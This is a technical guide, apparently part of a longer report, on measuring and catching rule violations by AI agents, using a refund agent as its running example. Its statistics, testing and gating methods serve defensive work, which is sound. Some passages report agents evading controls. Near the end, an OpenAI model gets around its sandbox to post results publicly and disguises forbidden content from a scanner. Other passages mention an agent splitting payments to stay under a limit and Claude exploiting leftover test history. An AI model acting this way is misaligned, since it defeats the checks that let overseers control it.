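Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased unless violations are as common in the labelled sample as in live traffic. They also show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid when those rates differ, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. A team that has labelled 100 known violations and 100 compliant runs can therefore use only the Rogan-Gladen correction. The corrected estimate may still be wrong, because the known violations may be easier to detect than typical ones,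 as the injected early stops were in Mohammadi's test.

According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume that earlier labels don't influence which items get labelled next. Reviewers break that assumption when they find a violation and then look for similar runs, though newer versions of the method allow some kinds of adaptive selection.

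Human reviewers' errors distort estimates of rare violations just as the judge's errors do. A reviewer who wrongly marks one compliant run in 500 as a violation doubles the retailer's estimated rate. Having a second person check each run marked as a violation removes most of this error and takes little time, because few runs are marked. In Pinterest's tests, a majority vote of three trained reviewers matched expert labels better than a single reviewer did.

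### Choosing which runs to review

If the true violation rate is *r*, the chance that a team finds no violations in *n* random runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives an upper limit of roughly 3 ÷ *n*, known as the rule of three. If a team finds no violations in 3,000 runs, it can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. This limit assumes that the reviewers would have caught every violation. It also applies only to the period they sampled, because the rate could rise later if, for example, a customer finds a way to get the agent to break the rules and shares it.

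Published safety results often need to be interpreted in light of sample size and monitor error. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no cases of a certain kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.11%. The paper also cites OpenAI's report that a monitor flagged 0.17% of 100,000 responses from its o1 model. If that monitor had a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 100 of the 170 flags would be false.

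Estimating a violation rate precisely takes much more work than setting an upper limit on it. To estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value, reviewers need to find about 100 violations. If the rate is 0.2%, they have to label about 48,000 randomly chosen runs, and if it is 0.02%, about 480,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues propose a way to reduce this cost. They take a model before and after safety training, reverse the effect of the training until failures become common, measure the rate there and extrapolate back. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, they could estimate failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. But the method needs both versions of the model and the probabilities they assign to every possible next token, and a retailer that rents its model from a provider normally has neither. The researchers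 tested the method on short pieces of code, not long agent runs.

Automatic scoring of a sample has a similar weakness. If five runs in a week break a rule and the platform scores a random 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that it misses all five and the dashboard shows no violations for that week.

A team can find more violations with the same effort by reviewing risky runs more often, but it then has to weight the results. The retailer could use its judge's flags as the measure of risk. Instead of 2,000 random runs, its reviewers could label 500 of the 2,176 flagged runs and 1,500 of the 97,824 that passed. Each violation they find counts as one divided by its chance of selection:

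| Group | Chance of selection | Weight of each violation | Violations found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 in 2,176 | 4.35 | 41 | 178 |
| Passed | 1,500 in 97,824 | 65.2 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 178 violations, or 0.18%. Without weights, the 41 violations in 2,000 sampled runs would give 2.05%. This design's margin of error averages about ±0.09 percentage points, compared with ±0.20 for random sampling. However, the estimate from any one sample depends partly on luck. One violation among the sampled runs that passed would have raised the estimate to 244. The sample contained none, but by the rule of three, there could still be nearly 200 violations among all the runs that passed.

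Pinterest uses the same approach with a continuous risk score. The score affects only an item's chance of selection, and a separate judge decides whether the item breaks the policy. In three policy areas, selecting items this way yielded 6 to 11 times as many violations per sample as selecting by number of views alone. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, moderate emphasis on risk made the confidence interval 46% narrower, but strong emphasis made it 2.9 times wider than moderate emphasis did, because a few items that were unlikely to be selected had very large weights.

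An out-of-date risk score is less of a problem. In the same simulations, a badly degraded score widened the interval by 63% but didn't bias the estimate. The estimate fails if some runs can never be selected. For example, a retailer that reviews only refunds above $200 learns nothing about the rest. Pinterest avoids this by giving even its lowest-risk items a small chance of selection. It also measures its judge's error rates on items from the same weighted sample, because risky items may be harder to judge.

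### Attempted and completed violations

A gate changes what the violation rate measures. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 violations in September and the gate misses 17% of them, so 170 go through. In October, the company improves the gate so that it misses only 5%, but a new prompt makes the agent attempt 2,000 violations, of which 100 go through. Completed violations have fallen by 41% while attempts have doubled. Customers are better off, but the company depends more on the gate. If the gate failed for a day, the harm would be twice what it would have been in September.

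An attempt to break a rule is evidence about the agent even when it causes no damage. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, for example, has an entry for agents that attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live database.

The number of refusals is not a count of attempted violations. It includes false blocks, and it counts an agent's repeated attempts separately. To separate these effects, a team needs five counts:

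| Count | What to record | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Every call the model outputs, with repeats linked | Mistaking one stubborn run for many violations |
| Refused | The rule and reason, and for a sample, whether the refusal was correct | Counting false blocks as attempted violations |
| Allowed | Whether a rule, a model or a person allowed it | Assuming that everything allowed was compliant |
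| Completed | Whether the action took effect | Counting a payment that the bank rejected |
| Overridden | Who reversed a refusal, and why | Blaming the gate for a person's decision |

With reviewed samples of refused and allowed calls, the team can then calculate:

*attempted violations = correct refusals + violations that the gate allowed*

*miss rate = violations that the gate allowed ÷ attempted violations*

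In September, there would be 830 correct refusals and a miss rate of 170 ÷ 1,000, or 17%. The 830 are easy to estimate because a large share of refused calls are violations, but the 170 missed violations are hard to estimate. If they are spread over a million allowed calls, reviewers would have to read about 17,600 random calls for a 95% chance of finding even one. Sampling by risk is most valuable for finding these misses, though a risk score that relies on the same signs as the gate will tend to miss the same violations.

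Refusals that a manager overrides should be counted separately from the gate's misses. If the refund then goes through, the gate may have blocked a refund that the rules allowed, or the manager may have broken the rule.

### Alerts and the people who answer them

For a rule that code can check on every run, such as the manager's approval, a single failure should raise an alert, without any statistics. Alerts on rates are harder to set. Besides simple thresholds, Grafana can track a target pass rate over a rolling 28 days and warn a team when failures are using up the permitted margin too fast. It recommends a target once an evaluation has 50 scores in that period, but that is too few to estimate the rate of a rare violation, since 50 passes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%.

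Checking often also produces false alarms. If a team tests for a change every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. With four rules, it is over 99%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which for one rule over 30 days gives a false alarm rate of about 0.17% per test. Real changes then take longer to detect.

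Pinterest averages its estimates over seven days and alerts an engineer only when the week-to-week change is large enough for its sample to detect reliably. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, it can detect changes as small as 5% to 6.5% in the three policy areas it describes. The retailer has about 47 violations a week, so even with perfect labels on every run, the smallest increase it could reliably detect is about 58%, to 74 a week.

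The retailer's imperfect judge makes this worse. It flags about 73 runs a day, and that number normally varies by about 8 in either direction. If the agent broke the rule twice as often, the judge would flag only about 6 more runs a day. A fall in the judge's specificity from 98% to 97.8% would have about the same effect, so an alert on the flag rate can't show whether the agent or the judge has changed. After an alert, Pinterest has the judge relabel the same items and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to experts before it accepts the change as real. Larger samples don't help with judging errors or shifts in the mix of topics, which often cause more of the daily variation than sampling does, according to Dobi and colleagues.

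Somebody also has to read the flagged runs. At 20 minutes each, the retailer's 2,176 flags would take 725 hours a month, or about four hours for each real violation. Sending only the gift card refunds to the judge would reduce this to 92 hours. Teams can also have a second judge check the flags. If the second judge had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 202 flags would remain, 162 of them real. But judges share many of their mistakes, as Mohammadi found with three answers from one model, so the gain would be smaller.

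SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents checked tens of millions of runs in five months and raised only about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, roughly seven a day. Many came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but this comparison covers only problems that somebody noticed.

A cheaper scorer may rank runs for review better than a language model does. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied false successes, in which an agent claims to have finished a task it did not finish. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies found 4 to 8 times as many of these as the best LLM judge for the same amount of human review. The classifiers must be fitted to the company's own kind of task, and the study did not test them on other rule violations.

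## Detecting regressions between versions of an agent

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 that users experienced as a decline. On March 4, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits. On March 26, they released code meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn as well, so the agent kept losing the reasoning behind its actions. On April 16, they added a prompt instruction limiting the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies, which made its coding worse.

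Internal tests had shown a slight loss from the first change, and Anthropic accepted it for speed until users objected. The tests missed the regressions from the other two changes. Several weeks of testing the prompt instruction showed no regression, but when engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

### What can make an agent worse

None of those changes involved a new model. The refund agent could get worse in at least seven ways:

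| What changes | Possible effect on the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model | A new model skips the identity check when a customer sounds sure of herself |
| Prompt | An instruction to be brief removes the explanation of a partial refund |
| Tool | The order tool starts returning prices in cents, and the agent proposes $26,000 |
| Policy text | Someone replaces "refunds above $200" with "large refunds" |
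| Retrieved document | An old returns guide moves to the top of the search results |
| Gate | A new rule refuses valid refunds |
| Provider | The same model runs on faulty servers |

An agent can get worse even when the team running it has changed nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

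*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of tests after any change to the provider, model version, prompts or search ranking, and after major updates to the documents. Anthropic also advises Claude Code users to run their tests on a schedule. Teams need scheduled runs to catch changes that the provider doesn't announce.

### Building a test set from traces

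Failed runs from live use make good tests because they contain real requests and real data, as LangChain's *LLM observability & monitoring* (2026) points out. Suppose the refund agent paid $260 for the espresso machine without asking the manager. The shop could turn that trace into a test in four steps:

1. **Choose the failure.** The shop picks this run because the violation is serious and could happen again.
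2. **Remove personal data.** It replaces the customer's name, address and order number with invented ones, using the same replacement everywhere so that the identity check still works.
3. **Restore the starting state.** It recreates the order and payment tables as they were before the run, and fixes the date. Otherwise the test will start failing when the 30-day period for complaints runs out.
4. **Write the expected result.** The payments table should contain one refund of $260, the mail server should have one confirmation, and the approval should come before the payment.

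Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, which is enough while changes to the agent still have large effects. Two experts should agree on whether a run passes, and a known correct solution should pass every check. Each run needs a clean environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history left by earlier attempts.

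The test set should also include cases that call for the opposite behavior. If a shop tests only whether its agent asks for approval when required, it may end up with an agent that asks the manager to approve even a $15 refund.

Testing a new version only on runs that previously failed can make a useless fix seem to work. If an agent fails at random in one run out of ten, and a team collects 50 of those failures and reruns them without changing anything, about 45 will succeed. The team therefore has to rerun the old version on the same tests before crediting the new one with any improvement.

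### Replaying a recorded run

Replaying a case with stored tool results instead of real tools takes the fewest resources of any way to rerun it. This works only while the new version makes the same calls. If the recorded run looked up an order by its number and the new version searches by email address, the record contains no result for the new call. Recorded conversations have the same problem. A customer's "yes, go ahead" makes no sense if the new version has just asked for her postcode.

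*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) avoids part of this problem by replaying only some steps. A developer marks each point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses a route, then decides which of these points run live. The others return their recorded results. In one of the six test cases, an agent had confused the order number with the refund amount. The test replays the model's faulty request but runs the refund tool live, so it passes only if the tool now blocks the payment.

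Full replay, which replays every step, could not detect regressions. The tests failed on the faulty code, the corrected code and harmless edits because full replay returned the recorded refund whatever the tool's new code did. Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools. Partial replay flagged 51 of them, including every change that let the unsafe action through again, while full replay flagged none.

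If the agent makes more or fewer of the replayed calls than before, the software stops with an error. It doesn't detect when the same calls come in a different order. The six cases are short and use simulated models, so it's unclear how well the method works on long runs.

A test that replays a model's recorded request can check a new tool or gate. It can't check a new model or prompt, which might never produce that request, so testing those changes requires running the model live with tools that can handle any call it makes.

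### Simulated customers and environments

The tools in *τ-bench* are ordinary functions that read and change a test database, so they respond correctly to calls that no earlier run made. A language model plays the customer, following a hidden description of who she is and what she wants. The description has to allow only one correct outcome. If it didn't specify how she wants her refund, she might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and a correct agent would fail one of the runs. To find such gaps, the benchmark's developers ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined the tasks with low success rates.

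With a simulation, the shop can test hundreds of refunds overnight without paying anyone. But it needs live traces to learn how often real customers lie, change their minds or leave out the order number. The simulation also has to include the manager who takes 20 minutes to answer and the bank that rejects a transfer the next day. A change in the simulated customer can look like a regression in the agent. For example, JevAct's gain on telecom tasks disappeared when a different model played the customer. Both versions should therefore be tested with the same simulator.

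*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) also points to tests that compare related runs instead of requiring one exact output. For example, a test can check that rewording a complaint doesn't change the refund.

The computers that run the tests can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test of one Claude model on the same coding tasks under six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Strict limits killed some programs in the middle of a task, while generous limits let the agent use methods that needed more resources. Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps below 3 points between published scores unless the setups match. A refund agent needs far less memory than a coding agent, but a slow test database could still cause timeouts that are mistaken for a regression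 in the agent.

### How much scores vary by chance

An agent's score varies between evaluations even when the settings are identical. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this over 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. They tested three models in two harnesses at two randomness settings, repeating each evaluation ten times. The best and worst of ten identical evaluations differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

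The variation remained with the models' temperature set to zero, which in theory makes a model always choose the most likely next token. In one pair of runs, the model produced the same first 93 tokens and then worded its next thought differently. One run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole folder and succeeded.

An average score also hides whether an agent is reliable on any particular task. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k, which is the chance that all *k* runs of the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If every task has a 90% success rate and the runs are independent:

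*pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%*

An average of 90% could also come from an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth, and its pass^8 would be 90%. Real agents fall between these extremes. In the benchmark's original tests in 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of retail runs and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

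*τ-bench* estimates a task's pass^k as the share of all possible groups of *k* runs, drawn from the runs performed, in which every run succeeded. If nine of ten runs succeed, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 80%.

If all tasks were equally hard, a fall in the per-run success rate from 90% to 85% would lower pass^8 from 43% to 27%. The larger drop reflects how the decline affects a customer who needs the agent to work repeatedly, but it isn't stronger evidence of a decline.

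### How many runs a comparison needs

To detect a fall from 90% to 85%, a team needs about 680 independent runs of each version. This gives it an 80% chance of detecting the fall, known as the test's power, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The formula is:

*runs per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates, and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and error rate. For this drop, the result is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 683.

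Testing both versions on the same tasks can reduce this number, because a hard task then lowers both scores. The size of the saving depends on how often the versions disagree. Suppose only the old version succeeds on 8% of tasks and only the new one succeeds on 3%. The fall is still 5 points, but with one run of each version per task:

*tasks = 7.85 × (disagreement − fall²) ÷ fall² = 7.85 × (0.11 − 0.0025) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 338*

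If the versions' results were unrelated, they would disagree on 22% of tasks and pairing would save nothing. The next table assumes in every row that only the new version succeeds on 3% of tasks:

| Fall in success rate | Independent runs per version | Tasks, if both versions run on each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 | 120 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 | 340 |
| 90% to 87% | 1,770 | 780 |
| 90% to 89% | 14,700 | 5,500 |

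With 50 paired tasks, a team would have about a one in ten chance of detecting a 3-point fall in success rate. Detecting a provider fault that lowered the rate by 0.8 points would take about 23,000 independent runs before and after the fault.

Writing tasks is slow, so teams often run each one several times. But 50 tasks run 14 times each are not 700 independent runs, because a task that fails once will probably fail again. For estimating one version's success rate, they are worth:

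*700 ÷ [1 + (14 − 1) × ρ]*

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the results that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 0.5, the 700 runs give about as much information as 93 independent runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the same statistic to measure how consistent agents are.

Repeated runs help a team compare two versions on those 50 tasks, because both versions attempt the same tasks and much of the difference between tasks cancels out. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference typically takes nine runs of each version on each of their 500 tasks, or 4,500 runs per version. The result applies only to those 500 tasks. To generalise to other work, a team should calculate the change in success rate for each task and treat the tasks, not the runs, as its sample.

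*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. That is about right if the team already knows exactly that the old version succeeds 90% of the time. If the team has to measure the old version too, it needs about 210 runs of each version. The paper estimates that checking 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000, assuming $5 to $15 per run, but the 7,605 runs in its own experiments cost $227, or about 3 cents each. At 6 cents per run, 680 runs of each version of the refund agent would cost the shop about $82, so writing enough tasks is harder than paying for the runs.

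Teams can use fewer runs by stopping a test early, but repeating an ordinary significance test until it gives a significant result produces too many false alarms. Bhardwaj uses Wald's sequential test, which allows for repeated checks. To decide between success rates of 90% and 80%, a team starts a score at 1, doubles it after each failure and multiplies it by 0.89 after each success. The team reports a regression if the score is at least 16, and no regression if it is at most 0.21. Four failures or 14 successes in a row at the start would end the test. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this method reduced the number of runs by 78%.

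### The release decision

A release gate is a set of conditions that a new version must meet before it replaces the old one. The shop could set a hard limit on violations, so that a single unapproved refund above $200 blocks the release, but tolerate some loss of quality, such as a fall of up to 5 points in completed refunds.

By the rule of three, an agent that never violates the hard limit in 340 ordinary runs could still have a true violation rate of almost 0.9%. The shop should therefore include tasks that tempt the agent to break it, such as a customer who insists that the manager has already agreed.

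For the tolerance, "no significant difference" is a bad criterion, because a test with too few runs would nearly always meet it. The shop should check whether the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance. With 340 paired tasks and 11% disagreement, the possible verdicts are:

| Measured change | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −1 point | −4.5 to +2.5 | Release |
| −4 points | −7.5 to −0.5 | Inconclusive |
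| −9 points | −12.4 to −5.6 | Reject |

In the middle case, the agent has probably become worse, but the shop can't tell whether the loss exceeds 5 points. It can run more tasks or keep the old version. Bhardwaj also includes an inconclusive verdict, which prevents a team from treating missing evidence as a pass.

A tolerance can also hide a slow decline. Five releases that each lose 1 point could all pass, so the shop should compare each new version with a fixed older one as well as with the current one.

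Testing many metrics at once raises the number of false alarms, just as testing every day does. With 20 metrics, dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by 20 fixes this but nearly doubles the number of runs needed, to about 1,300 per version to detect a fall from 90% to 85%. Another option is to use fresh runs to retest any metric that looks worse. This removes most false alarms, but if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real regression, both tests will detect it only 64% of the time. The simplest solution is to choose in advance a few metrics that can block a release and use the rest for diagnosis.

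Too few metrics can also hide a regression. If gift card refunds make up 5% of tasks and their success rate drops from 90% to 60%, the overall rate falls by only 1.5 points. *CASPER* (2026) builds on a proposal to look for regressions in groups of related cases, because single cases are too noisy and the overall average is too coarse. Each group adds another comparison, so the shop should limit the groups to the kinds of refund it cares about most.

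### When the judge or the tests have changed

Suppose 92% of replies pass the shop's clarity judge in September and 86% in October, after the shop changed both the agent's prompt and the judge's model. To separate the two effects, the shop rescores the stored September runs with the new judge. If 87% now pass, the change of judge accounts for about 5 points of the 6-point drop.

A software update can change a judge even if its model stays the same, as happened with Mohammadi's. A team should therefore keep the judge's model version, prompt and software the same, and score the old and new agents' runs in the same session. It should also regularly rescore a set of human-labeled reference runs, since a provider can retire a model or change the servers that run it.

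Labeled runs from the old agent can't show whether the judge scores the new agent as accurately, so people should also label some of the new agent's runs before the team corrects for judge error.

Repairs to the tests can change scores just as much. Buchanan, Linderman and Re's *Benchmarks as Software* reports defects in 28 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of the 19 agents. The shop's tests can also become wrong when its policy changes. If it raises the approval limit to $300, a test that still requires approval for the $260 refund will fail an agent that correctly issues it without approval. After updating the tests, the shop has to rerun the old version of the agent on them before comparing scores.

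### When a new rule causes the regression

A gate can make an agent less useful although its model and prompt stay the same. Suppose the shop adds a rule that refuses a refund if the delivery address differs from the customer's own. This stops some fraud, but also blocks refunds to people who sent a present to a friend. If the shop introduces a new model at the same time, it should test all four combinations. With invented results, the shares of valid refunds completed might be:

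| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 84% |
| New model | 91% | 88% |

The new model scores higher than the old one under both sets of rules, perhaps because it more often asks the manager after a refusal. The rule lowers the score by 6 points with the old model and by 3 with the new one. A shop that tested only the old model with the old rules and the new model with the new rules would see a fall from 90% to 88% and might wrongly blame the model. Log-only mode would show how many live refunds the rule would refuse, but not how the agent would respond to a refusal.

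Conversely, if someone loosens a rule, completions may rise because the agent now pays refunds it should have refused, and the shop could mistake this for an improvement. The shop should report how many completions followed the rules and how many refusals were correct.

### Limited release and online evaluation

A version that passes the release gate usually goes to a small share of customers first. This limited release is a reasonable test of quality but a poor one for rare violations. The large retailer, with 100,000 runs a month, could send 5% of them to the new version, or about 167 a day. It would then take about two and a half days to detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 85%, but about seven weeks to detect a rise in the violation rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, even with perfect labels.

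A retailer comparing two versions of an agent should run both at the same time, so that a provider fault or a holiday rush affects both. It should assign versions by customer instead of by run. Otherwise a customer could start with the new version and get the old one on a later visit, making it unclear which version was responsible for the result.

Some faults take time to appear. The Claude Code bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and a bank can reject a refund the next day. Anthropic has since promised gradual releases, soak periods (a minimum time in limited use before a wider release) for changes that might reduce capability, and having more staff use the exact version that customers receive. Anthropic was already releasing to small groups before the 2025 faults, so gradual release alone does not guarantee that faults will be caught.

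In both episodes, user complaints led Anthropic to investigate, although at first it couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Outsiders can also investigate using stored traces. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls.

After full release, the retailer keeps scoring live runs with the same scorers to compare the results with those from the limited release. When it finds a new kind of failure, the team responsible for the incident writes a test for it, as Anthropic recommends, and every later version has to pass that test.

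## How teams combine blocking and scoring

A gate with fixed rules blocks only the actions someone thought to forbid. A scorer can find other violations, but only after they happen. Teams that run both can turn the scorer's findings into new rules for the gate, then use the scorer to check whether the gate blocks the right actions.

### From a scored run to an enforced rule

Suppose the refund agent sometimes reacts to a refused $260 payment by paying $130 twice. The gate compares each amount with the $200 limit and allows both. The shop could get from the first of these runs to a working rule in eight steps:

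1. The gate logs the call it refused and the two it allowed.
2. After the run, the scorers read all three calls. An LLM judge flags the run because the agent paid $260 in total without an approval.
3. Staff read the flagged runs and a sample of the others. Over a month, they confirm 12 split payments. They also find 5 customers who properly received two payments because two items had arrived broken.
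4. The shop turns one of the 12 runs into a test that the agent passes only by asking the manager. One of the 5 becomes a second test, which the agent passes by paying both refunds.
5. The shop checks whether a gate could have had the facts in time. By the second payment, the payments table already contained the first, so a gate with access to the table can add them up.
6. The shop writes a rule that refuses any refund that would take the total for one item above $200 without approval, and runs it in log-only mode.
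7. When the logged refusals look right, the shop enforces the rule. The refusal message tells the agent to ask the manager.
8. The scorers now read the new rule's refusals too, and staff label a sample of them to find false blocks.

The cycle then repeats, because the agent may find a workaround, such as recording the second payment against a different item. Many recurring violations never reach step 6. If the agent forgets to send confirmation emails, the better fix is to have the refund tool send them. If the agent invents promises in its replies, the wording varies too much for a fixed rule, so the shop might change the prompt and leave detection to the judge.

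Some actions never reach the gate, which is another reason to score whole runs. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent could do harm inside Codex's sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for this, including monitoring the agent's written reasoning.

Step 8 is easy to skip because a refusal looks like a success. Anthropic reports that about 10% of recent Claude Code sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a refusal by auto mode, and cites this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure alone can't show that, because it would be the same if every refusal had blocked a legitimate action.

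### Log-only mode

AgentCore has two settings called LOG_ONLY. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that one applies to a single rule. AgentCore tests that rule on every live request and logs the result, while the other rules stay in force. The other setting applies to the whole policy engine, the set of rules attached to a gateway. The gateway then refuses nothing, whatever the settings of the individual rules. A shop that wants to try one new rule but changes the engine's setting by mistake will stop enforcing its $200 limit.

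For each trial rule, AWS counts matches, which are requests the rule applied to, and decision flips, which are requests whose outcome the rule would have changed. Suppose the shop is considering a lower refund limit and adds a trial rule that forbids refunds above $150. In one week the agent proposes 90 refunds above $150, and the existing limit already refuses 60 of them. AWS would report 90 matches and 30 flips. Staff should read the 30, because only the new rule would stop them.

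If the number of flips stays at zero, AWS takes that as a sign that enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. But a rule with its limit in cents instead of dollars might also produce zero flips, so the shop should also test the rule on a few deliberate violations. AWS warns that it sometimes evaluates trial rules only partially. It counts those cases separately, and the shop should check that count before trusting a zero.

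AWS tests each trial rule against the rules in force but not against the other trial rules. If two trial rules would both refuse the same refund, AWS counts a flip for each, so adding up the flips overstates the effect of enforcing both.

The trial also has to last long enough to include unusual customers. A rule that added up refunds per order instead of per item would wrongly refuse customers with two broken items. The shop gets only about five of these customers a month, so a one-week trial has a 31% chance of including none, in which case the shop would enforce the faulty rule. If that happens, it can return the rule to log-only mode without deleting it.

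### What old traces can't show

A trial in log-only mode may take weeks, but the shop can run a new rule over the months of traces it already has in minutes and list the calls the rule would have blocked. Tether tested its gate on recorded runs in much the same way.

This method works only up to the first refusal. In the old trace, the second $130 payment went through and the agent wrote a friendly reply. If a gate had refused the payment, the agent might have asked the manager, told the customer that she could have only half her money, or recorded the payment against another item. Everything later in the trace follows from a payment the gate would have stopped, so a count of later refusals in the same run is unreliable. Log-only mode has the same limit.

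| Method | Requests | Does it show what the rule would refuse? | Does it show what the agent does next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the rule over old traces | Real, from the past | Up to the first refusal in each run | No |
| Log-only mode | Real, live | Up to the first refusal in each run | No |
| Rerunning old cases with the rule enforced | Reconstructed | Yes | Yes, in a test environment |
| Enforcing the rule for a few customers | Real, live | Yes | Yes |

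It makes sense to try the methods in the order the table lists them. Checking a rule against old traces quickly shows whether it would refuse hundreds of ordinary refunds, and the later methods take more work or put customers at risk.

### Tests and a pausing monitor at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes most of this cycle for an internal model designed to work on one problem for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered. In one case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox and then posted them publicly on GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked its attempt to reach other systems' private solutions, and the model disguised the forbidden content so the scanner no longer recognised it. Each step in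 such a run can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the run as a whole.

OpenAI paused access to the model. The company built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor. The monitor reads the whole run so far and can pause it and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user can let the run continue. A pause suits uncertain cases because a false alarm delays the user but doesn't prompt the agent to try another route.

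OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it published no counts. One miss was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop in its working environment. The low severity rating seems to reflect the actual harm more than what the command would have done if it had finished.

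OpenAI also warns that a rerun may not repeat the original misbehaviour, because the model's choices vary and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. A clean rerun can therefore mean that the agent never tried to misbehave, not that the safeguard worked. The refund shop can tell which happened by running each case several times with and without the rule. If the agent tries to split the payment in 6 of 10 runs without the rule, 10 runs with it should contain several refusals. If they contain none, either the rule is broken or the two sets of runs differ in some other way.

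### Products that join the two

AgentCore sends its policy counts and its evaluation scores to the same monitoring service, CloudWatch. The shop could notice that refusals jumped on the day its helpfulness score fell, and check whether a new rule had caused both. It can also set alarms on the scores, such as AWS's example of an alarm for when politeness falls by more than 10% over eight hours. Someone still has to read the runs behind a low score and decide which rule, if any, would have prevented the problem.

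Agent Control uses one mechanism for blocking and for logging. Galileo, a company that makes evaluation software, built it and released it as open source. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, announced support for it in *Runtime Guardrails for Strands Agents with Agent Control*. Each control has four parts:

| Part | What it sets | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | When the check runs | Before a call to the email tool |
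| Selector | Which data it reads | The text of the email |
| Evaluator | How it assesses the data | A pattern that matches card numbers |
| Action | What happens on a match | Deny, steer, warn, log or allow |

Because the action is separate from the evaluator, the shop could start a control with "log", change it to "steer" when the matches look right, and end with "deny". The controls are on a central server, so nobody has to change the agent's code or redeploy it. But the agent's behaviour can then change while its version number stays the same, which makes the cause of a regression harder to find, so each trace should record which controls were active.

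Steering means the agent receives a correction and tries again. In a demonstration that Strands Agents describes, a bank's agent drafts a monthly summary email containing a customer's full account number. A steer control finds the number and returns an instruction to show only the last four digits and round the amounts. The agent rewrites the draft, and two deny controls check it for passwords and internal data before the agent sends it.

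The steering in the demonstration works because the prompt tells the agent to write a draft before it calls the email tool. If the agent skipped the draft, the account number might be emailed, because the two deny controls check for other things. If the rule must always hold, the shop needs a check on the tool call itself, regardless of any earlier corrections.

An Agent Control evaluator can be a text pattern, a list, a check on data structure or a language model made by Galileo. The announcement gives no speed or accuracy figures for the language model, which an operator would need before setting it to "deny".

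### When a scorer can become a gate

A gate must allow or block an action before it happens, so a scorer is suitable only if it works on unfinished runs. The shop can test this by cutting its labelled runs off just before the payment and applying the scorer to what remains. The gate's accuracy should be estimated from these shortened runs, and it may be much lower than the scorer's accuracy on finished runs.

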